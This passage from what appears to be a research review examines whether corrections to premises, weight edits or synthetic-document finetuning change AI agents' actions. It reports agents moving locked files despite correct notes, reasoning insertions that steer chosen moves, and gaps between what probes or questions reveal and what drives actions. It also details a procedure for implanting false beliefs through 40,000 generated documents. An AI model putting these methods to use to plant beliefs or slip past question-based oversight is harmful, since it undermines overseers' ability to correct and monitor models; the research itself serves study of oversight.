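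Most of the benefit came from reasoning about the current command. When Mouseli and Moayedi removed all earlier reasoning from the prompt, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was only half a percentage point higher than when they kept it. The earlier reasoning was more useful in episodes of sixteen turns, where keeping it cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked log 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the file's last written status was "locked" and had not changed since. In a related test, the model answered questions about such unchanged files almost perfectly. This suggests that most of the agent's errors involved facts it could report correctly, and that it didn't need reasoning to keep track of those locks.

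Mouseli and Moayedi then tested whether giving the agent the correct facts would be enough. They stopped saved episodes just before a command and inserted different kinds of text, testing each kind on the same 400 prompts. One kind was an accurate table of every file's location and lock, which in effect corrected all of the agent's beliefs at once. The cells show violations out of attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
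|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Rows of dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Accurate table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

With the table in view, both models could say almost perfectly which files were locked, but they often moved files that the table listed as locked. Qwen3-8B also checked a file's status only 18 times, compared with 155 times without the table, and tried to move more files. Its violation rate fell, but its violations rose from 21 to 32. The agents couldn't reason after reading the table, so they might have used it better if they had been able to plan first.

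### Notes that go out of date

A supervisor could also tell an agent what has changed without changing its note. Mouseli and Moayedi tested something similar with 150 saved situations per model, in which the agent had correctly noted whether a file was locked. They ran each situation once unchanged and once with an announcement that the file had just been locked or unlocked, which made the note wrong. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B moved the file, out of 75 cases in each row.

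| Situation | Note still right | Note made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File becomes locked, no reasoning | 36 | 31 |
| File becomes locked, with reasoning | 52 | 21 |
| File becomes unlocked, no reasoning | 3 | 9 |
| File becomes unlocked, with reasoning | 0 | 19 |

The researchers summarise such results as update sensitivity, the average change in whether the agent moves the file, counted as positive when the change fits the new lock. An agent that always changed its behaviour to fit would score 1, and one with no net response would score 0. Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 without reasoning and 0.33 with it, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.11 and 0.31.

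When Qwen3-8B didn't reason, the outdated note made it more likely to move the newly locked file. It did so in 31 cases with its notes in the prompt and in 10 when the researchers removed them. An overseer who adds new information but leaves the old note in place may therefore get a worse result than one who deletes the note.

With reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 cases. Each time, its reasoning concluded that the file was unlocked, and that file's lock had already switched at least once. The model seems to have confused the new announcement with an earlier one. In a fresh run of the experiment, such moves fell from 26 to 13 when Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence and told the model that each was a separate event. The labels had no clear effect when the model didn't reason.

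### Changing one fact in finished reasoning

To find out what the commands depended on, Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. The models reasoned about each history separately, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning within each pair. With reasoning written for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked (45 pairs). Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the swap. When the reasoning was held constant, changing the history altered whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

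The swap worked equally well for Qwen3-8B when the file's lock had switched once since the start. It had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B in that case, because that model's own reasoning rarely led it to move the file, whether or not the file was locked.

A swap changes all of the reasoning, including the plan, so the researchers also tried changing only the stated lock value. As a control, they wrote the original lock words in capitals. In the locked histories, changing the value raised the log-probability of the move command by 4.2 for Qwen3-8B (28% of the effect of a full swap) and 1.5 for Qwen3.5-9B (23%). But it changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair across both models and both kinds of history.

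As in the first section's toy example, the claim changed the odds without changing the most likely action. An increase of 4.2 in log-probability makes a command about 67 times as likely, but this command had been so unlikely that the model still chose another.

In one example, the correction failed because the edited trace still contained the plan that the model had based on the old fact. The trace listed alpha.log as unlocked, but further down it still contained the conclusion "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)" and listed report.txt as the only unlocked file. The agent locked report.txt and left alpha.log where it was.

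I think this is the clearest evidence that changing a stated fact can fail to change an action, but it has two limitations. First, the edit didn't fully replace the old belief. The editing rule missed some statements, such as those covering several files at once, and Qwen3-8B still leaned towards "locked" on average when asked about the lock after the edit. Second, the edits were counterfactual, whereas a real correction would agree with the agent's history. That would probably not have helped much, because the history had so little influence once the reasoning was written.

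The agents' notes from earlier turns give some further evidence that plans matter. Mouseli and Moayedi kept only certain sentences from these notes and had the agents act without new reasoning. With no notes, Qwen3.5-9B made 9.75 violations per 100 decisions. The rate fell to 6 with sentences that only stated a lock, 3.25 with sentences about plans, and 2 with sentences that combined a lock with an action. Qwen3-8B's results went in the same direction, but the differences were too small to be clear.

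Asking an agent about a lock may also reveal little about what its commands depend on. Mouseli and Moayedi took activations from a run in which a file was locked, copied them into a run in which it was unlocked, and measured how far the output shifted. For Qwen3-8B, copying the activations from the part of the history after the lock statement reproduced up to 57% of the difference between the runs in the move command, but no more than 19% of the difference in the answer to a question about the lock. Copying the activations from the words of the question reproduced up to 72% of the difference in the answer. The model may therefore recompute whether the file is locked when asked, but use information stored elsewhere to produce its command.

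### The belief–action gap in a maze

Okcu and colleagues measured the mismatch between belief and action as a quantity, using the maze with a key and a door described earlier. They define it as follows:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best single action − expected value of the action taken

Both expected values use the agent's estimated belief about where it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. In the paper's constructed example, the agent isn't sure which square it is on, so moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right has 2.47. The agent moves right, so the gap is 1.48. If it could learn its exact position before choosing, it could expect 5.34, which is 1.39 more than moving up. The researchers count this loss from not knowing its position separately from the gap.

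The study estimated the agent's beliefs with probes. It inferred how much the agent values each square from its choices, by fitting a model in which the agent tends to move towards squares it values more. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. The loss from not knowing rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the probes' estimates of the agent's state had become less certain.

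These numbers depend on how well the fitted values describe the agent, which is not very well. On held-out situations, the values predicted 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Poorly fitted values can produce a gap even if the agent acts consistently on its beliefs, so the smaller gap after reasoning may partly reflect a better fit.

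In a more direct test that didn't rely on fitted values, the researchers cut the agent's reasoning off at many points, made it choose a move immediately, and asked it six questions about its current state: whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Its preferred move changed 682 times across 46 decisions. At least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. The preferred move went from optimal to suboptimal 161 times, and all six answers stayed right in 66 of those cases.

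An overseer who watched only those answers would have missed most of the changes in the agent's plan. But the questions covered only the agent's immediate surroundings, the key and the door, so the agent could have changed its beliefs about the route to the goal without any of the six answers showing it. Including the answers also improved forecasts of whether a good choice was about to get worse.

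### Inserting an action

Okcu and colleagues also changed the agent's preferred move by adding one sentence to its reasoning. The sentence claimed to have checked the grid again and ended with "the correct move here is", followed by the agent's second choice. The agent then had to choose immediately. It always switched to the named move when it had given its original move a probability below 0.7. It switched 92.5% of the time when that probability was between 0.7 and 0.85, 90% between 0.85 and 0.95, and 62.5% above 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

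Longer insertions also changed the model's move. When the researchers paired one situation with reasoning from another that had led to a different move, the model gave that other move an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, compared with about 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning shifted its choice to the intended action in only 1% of cases.

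These results show what the model would do if it had to act immediately. Models in the earlier experiments often recovered from an inserted error, so with more time to reason, this model might have gone back to its first choice.

Targeted edits to the model's activations were much less effective. Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations for up to the last twelve tokens of reasoning. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of equal size. Copying in a small component of the activations from another run never produced the intended move. Copying in the full activations for those tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

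The researchers had chosen this location because they could decode from it how decided the model was, which is different from the move it favoured. The edits also targeted the move, not a belief about the maze, so they don't show whether correcting an internal belief would work.

### Premises and conclusions

Together, the file-lock and maze experiments suggest that an agent's next action depends mainly on the conclusion of its reasoning. If so, correcting a premise would have little effect on the action while the old conclusion remains. The Qwen3 models that answered questions from documents similarly relied on the last line of their reasoning.

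The comparison isn't fair, though, because the studies used different edits, models and tasks. Mouseli and Moayedi changed facts in the middle of finished reasoning and left a contradictory plan below them, while Okcu and colleagues put a new conclusion at the very end and forced an immediate choice. Neither team tried the other's edit, for example by changing only the plan in the file task or inserting a false claim about a wall in the maze.

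*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test with a driving model built at the carmaker Li Auto. The model takes a camera image, describes the scene, analyses it, states a decision and then gives a navigation command. In the paper's example, it notes a right-turn exit sign, reasons that the sign applies to the junction ahead and decides to turn right. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed text that didn't match the scene, its F1, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

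That replacement changed both the premises and the conclusion. In another test, Lin and colleagues kept the model's own description of the scene but randomly inverted the direction words, and F1 fell to 16.80%. The model rarely gave the right answer, even though the image and most of the scene description still supported it. They conclude that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning.

This is evidence that conclusions matter, but it doesn't cleanly separate their effect from that of premises. Direction words also appear in the scene descriptions, as in "right-turn exit sign", and the paper doesn't make clear whether those were left unchanged. The navigation command also nearly repeats the stated decision, so the model could produce it almost by copying.

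Results from the same model on a second task suggest that an edited conclusion controls an action best when the action simply restates it. In this task, the model had to output a series of points for the car to follow. Inverting the direction words increased the average error from 1.83 to 1.88 metres, and the mismatched text increased it to 2.00 metres. Lin and colleagues call this a comparable degradation, but the increase of about 3% from inverting the direction words is much smaller than the 77% fall in F1.

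Lin and colleagues also trained a version that gives its command before the explanation. This raised F1 to 74.50%, the highest of the designs they compared directly on this point. Correcting the explanation in this version could not affect the command, because the model has already given it.

Evidence from advice-giving supports the same conclusion. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which values they would encourage in a given situation, then checked whether the models' advice reflected those values. Reasoning before giving advice reduced the match in three of four models. When other AI agents revised the models' output, rewriting the final reply improved the match more reliably than repairing the reasoning. This is partly to be expected, because rewriting the reply changes the text that the researchers score.

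Editing a conclusion also requires more knowledge from an overseer, who may know that a file is unlocked but not what the agent should do next. Deleting the old plan and having the agent write a new one, as suggested earlier for chains of thought, would avoid this problem, but none of these experiments tested exactly that. The closest evidence comes from the outdated notes, where Qwen3-8B reasoned afresh after the announcement and still moved the newly locked file in 28% of cases.

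## Does a fact edited in the weights reach the conclusions that depend on it?

The corrections described so far changed text in a prompt or a chain of thought, whereas knowledge editing can change a language model's weights. After such an edit, the model usually gives the new fact when asked for it directly. Its conclusions that depend on the fact change much less often, although some recent methods do better.

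### How an edit changes the weights

ROME (Meng et al., 2022) changes one fact in one layer. MEMIT (Meng et al., 2023) changes many facts at once across several layers, and AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) adds protection for facts that should stay the same. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) explains the approach that all three share.

A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Chrome, developed by, Google). An edit changes only the object, here to Apple. The methods edit the last weight matrix, W, in a layer's feed-forward network, and treat it as a store that maps keys to values. The key, k, is the list of numbers that enters W at the last token of the subject's name ("rome" in "Chrome"), averaged over several texts placed before the name. The value, v, is the list that comes out, so Wk = v. On this view, the key identifies Chrome and the value carries "developed by Google".

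To make the edit, the method first looks for a new value, v\*. It leaves the weights alone, adds an adjustable vector to the activations at that token, and tunes the vector until the model continues "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple". It then calculates a change to the weights, Δ, such that

(W + Δ)k ≈ v\*

The simplest change that does this exactly is

Δ = (v\* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀ is the key written as a row. Multiplying Δ by k gives v\* − v, the required shift. For any other key k′, the output shifts by the same vector times kᵀk′ / kᵀk, which measures how much the two keys overlap. A subject with no overlap is unaffected, and one with an overlap of a half gets half the shift.

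The published methods use more complicated formulas. AlphaEdit also requires ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ holds the keys for a sample of knowledge that should stay the same. But none of these formulas include what follows from the new fact.

### Success on the edited sentence

The method picks v\* to make the model complete the edited sentence with the new object. If the model does so, the optimisation worked, but we have learned little about whether the model will use the fact elsewhere.

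Common scoring methods also make success look easier. Park and colleagues used AlphaEdit to write 1,000 facts from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one at a time. They counted an edit as successful if every token of the new answer was the model's top choice given the correct tokens before it, and the success rate was 96.5%. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the same number of edits with the same method, model and dataset, also one at a time, but they let the model write freely and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Their success rate was 61.0%. The two studies chose their facts differently, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

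### A person moves to another country

Suppose a model's weights encode that Ana lives in France, and an edit changes her country to South Korea. The model should now give Seoul as the capital of the country where she lives, Korean as its official language and the won as its currency. If the weights already encode these facts about South Korea, the model only has to combine them with the new one.

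In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) ran a test like this with invented people and companies. One was Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. They then asked the model for the currency of his birth country, or the capital of the country where he spent his adult life. The model had no old facts about Jacobson to compete with the new ones, which should make this easier than moving Ana.

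A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 91.2% of the plain versions of the questions, such as "What is the capital of Korea?" After MEMIT added the new facts to its weights, it correctly answered 16.0% of the questions that relied on a fact about the invented person or company, up from 8.0% before the edit. With ordinary further training on the text instead, it answered 12.0% correctly. With the same text in the prompt, it answered 63.1% correctly, so it could often do the reasoning when the prompt contained the new fact.

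### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Researchers call the changes that an edit causes in other facts, whether wanted or not, ripple effects. RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, tests for them in six ways:

- Subject aliasing: the new fact should hold when a question uses another name for Ana.
- Composition I: facts about the new object should carry over, so the capital of Ana's country is Seoul.
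- Composition II: the new fact should be reachable from another subject. If Ana is Tom's sister, then Tom's sister lives in South Korea.
- Logical generalisation: facts that follow from the relation itself should change. If an edit makes Ben Ana's brother, Ana becomes Ben's sister.
- Preservation: if a relation has several answers, adding one should leave the others. A new sibling for Ana doesn't replace Tom.
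- Relation specificity: other facts about Ana, such as her date of birth, should stay the same.

Park and colleagues made 100 single edits to facts about popular subjects. They compared MEMIT and AlphaEdit with their own method, SUIT, which removes from the key what many subjects share. A perfect score on every test is 1.

| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
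| Composition I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Composition II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical generalisation | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

The zeros for composition II are surprising because the answer is just the new object, which an edited model readily gives when the question names the subject. One possible reason is that the edit depends on a key computed from Ana's name, and "Tom's sister" may not produce a similar key in the edited layer. Three methods all score exactly zero, though, so the cause could also be too few suitable questions or strict scoring.

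Some of the successes may come from copying the edited sentence. Liu and colleagues found that for 31.9% of the questions in their RippleEdits test set, the answer appears word for word in that sentence. On questions whose answers should change but don't appear there, MEMIT raised a small Llama model's score only from 9.2% to 12.7%. Many of these questions involve obscure people, though, and the model may never have learned the other facts needed to answer them, such as who someone's siblings are.

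Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, used RippleEdits with a different measure, so their percentages aren't comparable with the scores above. Across five methods, edits to GPT-J updated an average of 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but also damaged 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. Damage was more common when the keys of those facts were close to the edited key, as we would expect from the overlap in the simple formula. AlphaEdit did the most damage, at 71.2%, so protecting a general sample of knowledge did not protect the edited fact's neighbours.

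MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) is a set of questions that each require a chain of two to four facts, at least one of them edited. In the EtCon study, models edited with AlphaEdit correctly answered 13.9% of two-step questions, 11.3% of three-step questions and 9.5% of four-step questions. The unedited model had correctly answered 69.1%, 36.2% and 85.4% of the original versions. But the edited models gave the new fact only 20.4% of the time, so many of the chains failed because the edit didn't work, rather than because of the reasoning that followed.

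### A theory of the damage

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why small edits do widespread damage. A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Let c be the shift that an edit causes along one direction, and let σ/√n be the typical size of the activations along it, measured over n inputs. The relative change is

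R = √n · |c| / σ

In a hypothetical example, a shift of 0.01 is only 0.1% of the typical activation where activations are around 10, but ten times the typical activation where they are around 0.001. The researchers found that σ in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B was about 40 million times as large in the strongest direction as in the weakest. Repeated edits can add to these distortions, and they also shift the directions themselves.

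A large relative change in a weak direction might have no effect on the model's answers. Ren and colleagues don't assume that these directions carry meaning, and they call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis. They found that greater distortion went with worse answers to questions that depend on the edit, with rank correlations of −0.86 for ROME and −0.81 for MEMIT. For AlphaEdit the correlation was 0.35 and not statistically significant. Yet after a long series of AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new fact 69.5% of the time but correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions that depended on it. The theory therefore seems better at explaining why models collapse under ROME and MEMIT than why a stable edit doesn't change the answers that depend on it.

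### When the edited model reasons at length

Ren and colleagues also edited a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. After a single AlphaEdit edit, it gave the new fact in 43% of cases and answered 8.9% of dependent questions correctly, compared with 4.4% for the unedited model. In their case studies, some edits produced the right next token, but the model's reasoning then returned to the old fact. Sometimes the model made up a plausible explanation that kept its reasoning coherent, or lost track of the question. With Ana, for instance, a model might start from South Korea, recall that she works in Lyon, and either conclude that she lives in France or invent a temporary posting abroad.

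This resembles how reasoning models correct errors that researchers plant in their text. An edited fact can conflict with much else the model has learned, and that other knowledge has more chances to come up in a long chain of thought. Many benchmark edits are deliberately false, so a model that returns to the old fact is often right. A real correction might last longer if the model's related knowledge already agreed with it.

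The same reasoning model did use new facts, however, when Ren and colleagues stored them as text and added the relevant ones to its prompt. It gave the new fact 85% of the time and answered 41.9% of the questions that depend on it. The EtCon paper suggests that weight edits are fragile because researchers optimise them on a fixed text, whereas a model in use continues from text it wrote itself. AlphaEdit also does poorly on tests of how deeply a model holds a new belief.

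### Paths back to the old fact

Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, tested whether people could still get the old fact out of an edited model by asking for it in steps. They used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The model then answered "Ilvermorny" when asked directly. But before the edit, the researchers had mapped 100 chains of one to five questions that led from Harry to Hogwarts. One chain asks for Harry's house, Gryffindor, and then for the school Gryffindor belongs to. After the edit, 80 of the 100 chains still led to Hogwarts.

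For each chain, the paper multiplies the probabilities of the original answers and divides the product by its value before the edit. It then averages these ratios, giving more weight to short chains. A score of 0 means no chain still works. The paper gives an overall score of 0.78 for the Harry Potter edit, but its scores for each chain length imply about 0.63.

Across the full benchmark, the methods that removed more of these paths also damaged related knowledge more. On the same Llama model, AlphaEdit scored 0.51 for recovery of the old fact and 0.89 for preservation of related facts, while ROME scored 0.13 and 0.69. ROME's low recovery score is therefore poor evidence that its edit was more thorough, since damaging any link in a path also breaks it.

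It is also unclear how many of the paths should have disappeared. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*, argue that the correct consequences of an edit are often undefined. If Harry went to Ilvermorny, he may never have been in Gryffindor, or Gryffindor may be a house at Ilvermorny. The edit doesn't specify which, yet ThinkEval counts it as complete only when no path leads back to Hogwarts. Similarly, an edit that moves Ana to South Korea doesn't specify whether she has learned Korean or changed jobs.

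This objection is strongest for invented facts. When an editor corrects a real mistake, most of these questions have factual answers, though the editor may have to look them up and make further edits. The objection also doesn't apply to the failures on composition, because the capital of Ana's new country is not in doubt.

### Hidden or replaced

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the editing methods ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them. For each combination of method and model, they trained one mask on thousands of edits to make the model prefer its original answers again. The mask sets selected weights in an edited layer to zero. They then applied it to edits it had not been trained on.

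The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights. They made the original answer more probable than the new one for 82% to 90% of the training edits and 68% to 82% of the unseen ones. In 60% to 78% of the unseen cases, the masked model's top prediction also matched the unedited model's. A mask that only removes weights could hardly supply thousands of facts it was never trained on, so most of the old facts must still have been in the model. However, the unseen edits used the same ten relations as the training edits, and the study did not test AlphaEdit.

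Holmov and colleagues argue that the edits work because the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, which draws too much attention in later layers and keeps the old fact from reaching the output. The masks largely removed this extra attention. When the researchers applied a mask while ROME was making new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

They suggest that this explains why edits don't spread to related facts. It may be part of the reason, but completely erasing the old fact wouldn't solve the problem. Even if nothing remained of "Ana lives in France", the model could still store separate facts about her French employer and her flat in Lyon.

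### Training an edit to spread

Liu and colleagues developed PropMEND to train for these consequences directly. It uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to modify the weight change that ordinary training on a new fact would make. They train the hypernetwork on many example facts, rewarding changes that let the model answer questions that depend on each fact. On RippleEdits questions where the edit should change the answer and the new answer isn't in the edited sentence, the small Llama model scored 22.4% with PropMEND and 12.7% with the next-best editing method. Putting the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%.

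PropMEND did much better on their test with invented people and companies, but only for familiar material:

| Questions | MEMIT | PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 16.0% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 16.1% | 34.7% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 13.9% | 33.3% | 58.6% |
| Both new | 9.6% | 17.7% | 51.9% |

"New" means absent from the hypernetwork's training. A much larger hypernetwork with more training examples scored 98.5% on familiar material but only 17.8% when both were new. In a smaller version of the method, training on rewordings of the fact instead of questions that depend on it cut the score on familiar material from 56.7% to 10.6%. PropMEND thus seems to learn much more about how particular kinds of fact spread than about how to make any edit spread.

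EtCon trains each edit in two stages. The first changes selected feed-forward layers, using reasoning that the model wrote but with the new answer at the end. The second uses reinforcement learning to reward right answers and reasoning that agrees with them. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for consistency, the model often stated the new answer and then immediately reverted to the old one.

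On MQuAKE, EtCon scored 24.2%, 14.6% and 33.3% on questions with two, three and four steps. It scored well above AlphaEdit on the four-step questions, but its scores were still far below the unedited model's on the original questions. Much of the gain over AlphaEdit probably comes from more edits succeeding, because the model gave 54.1% of the new facts after EtCon and 20.4% after AlphaEdit. EtCon's training did not specifically reward answers to multi-step questions.

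Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a memory table in which they look up entries using the last few tokens of text. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes only entries in this table, not the feed-forward layers. Different wordings of a fact can use different entries, so the method has the model phrase each fact in several ways and updates the entries those phrasings use. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, it succeeded on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of new paraphrases.

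On MQuAKE, EngramEdit was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning when the model answered immediately. When the model reasoned step by step, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method, though the comparison did not include AlphaEdit. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing out an intermediate step makes the model look up the updated entry for the next fact. If Ana's name appears in the reasoning, the model can retrieve South Korea and continue to Seoul. Reasoning can help an edit spread, then, if the model retrieves the new fact each time its subject comes up. EngramEdit works only on models built with such a table.

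## Can training on documents make a new belief govern behaviour?

If a model trains on thousands of documents that treat a claim as true, it often acts on the claim afterwards, even in tasks that don't mention it. This works much better than editing single sentences into the weights, as long as the claim doesn't contradict basic knowledge. But most of the evidence comes from implanting false claims, so we know less about how well the method would correct a mistake.

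The method is called synthetic document finetuning. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 24 claims, using a version of a procedure that Rowan Wang and colleagues published earlier that year.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Suppose a researcher wants a model to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, instead of about 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

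1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, think of specific documents of each kind, write them and revise them.
3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
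4. Train the model to predict this text token by token, much as in its original training, but skip the tag when scoring its predictions.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each for most claims. Generating them with a small Claude model cost about $80 per claim.

Editing a single sentence leaves its consequences undefined, which was Hase and colleagues' objection to knowledge editing. The description in the first step can settle those consequences. If the new belief is that gravity weakens faster with distance, the description can specify whether a year still lasts 365 days. The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.

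Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of the documents by changing how many different prompts they used to generate them, while keeping the total at 40,000. The least varied version only reworded the description. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved performance where the claim was only indirectly relevant. This fits the earlier results for PropMEND.

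### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. It has three parts: generality (the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning), robustness (it keeps the claim under scrutiny and challenge), and internal representation (its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements).

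The tests of generality included practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and questions about consequences, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. They also included rough estimates of quantities the claim would affect, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment.

To test how robust the new belief was, researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

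Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one. The researchers dropped ambiguous answers, so the scores cover only the clear ones.

They sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible they were:

| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before that date | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
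| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The cake claim belongs to the last class. Results for the first class are the least informative because the original model already favoured many of those claims.

### Prompting, editing and documents compared

Slocum and colleagues implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared document training with AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method from the previous section, and with system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before a conversation. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.

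AlphaEdit did poorly on generality and robustness. The comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to break each description into many single-fact edits. Adding more rewordings of each one didn't reliably help.

Prompted and document-trained models both used the claims in related tasks, but document-trained models were more likely to keep them when challenged. For example, Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment, with 59% against, but the document-trained model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48% when told to rely on common sense. Given the same instruction, the prompted model answered that it had failed. In the debates, document-trained models usually defended their claims, while prompted models often gave them up.

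A model that has only learned to pretend to believe a claim could pass some of these tests. Slocum and colleagues checked this by telling an unmodified model to pretend a claim was true. It scored well on direct questions, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it also went along with the subtle claims and the claims about earlier events much less often than the document-trained models. This is good evidence that document training does more than teach a model to pretend.

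Longer reasoning didn't undo the training either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3 32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched from one version of the facts to the other in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still used the implanted figure of 450°F. By contrast, Ren and colleagues' reasoning model had sometimes overridden edits to its weights.

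The evidence for generality is less clear than the evidence for robustness, because an answer can mention a claim without depending on it. Researchers implanted the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci ratios, then asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect and estimated $23 million, while the AlphaEdit model ignored it and estimated $23.4 million. The document-trained model estimated $66 million and cited invented research from its training, but its calculation doesn't show how the claim affected the figure. The oven task is a better test, because the temperature in the program is the behaviour being tested.

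Evidence in the prompt could also override the trained belief. When a simulated web search returned the true account, document-trained models became much less likely to give the false one. False search results also strongly swayed the original model, so the effect probably reflects a general tendency to trust retrieved text. An agent with a corrected belief might therefore revert to the old one after reading an outdated page.

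### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Document training was least reliable for egregious falsehoods. One model was trained on a false law of gravity, in which doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used this law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

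An overseer who asked the model to review the law would therefore conclude that the training had failed, while one who looked at its calculations would conclude that it had worked. Okcu and colleagues found the same kind of split between report and action in their maze.

Training tended to work better on claims the model already found more plausible. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by comparing the probabilities the original model gave to the false and true answers, and this measure accounted for about 60% of the variation in results on most tests. More varied documents also helped with implausible claims. One such claim was that programmers commonly use a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. The model's answers to open questions matched this claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% after an equal amount of training on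 2,000 documents, repeated.

Labelling the documents as false made surprisingly little difference. The researchers added a warning to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and in another version they listed the specific errors. These warnings weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims. The original model could easily recognise the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but it still absorbed the claims when trained on them. Successful training therefore doesn't show that the model has judged a claim to be true, and it could instil a mistaken "correction" as easily as a right one.

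### What probes detect

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. For most types of claim, the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, in both document-trained and prompted models. Since prompted models often drop their claims when challenged, passing this test doesn't show that a belief will last.

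In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe to separate true from false on these and 20 untouched topics, each time testing it on one topic left out of its training. The probe missed all the false claims about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. It detected the subtle and egregious false claims.

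Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. The probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do.

### One model for any claim

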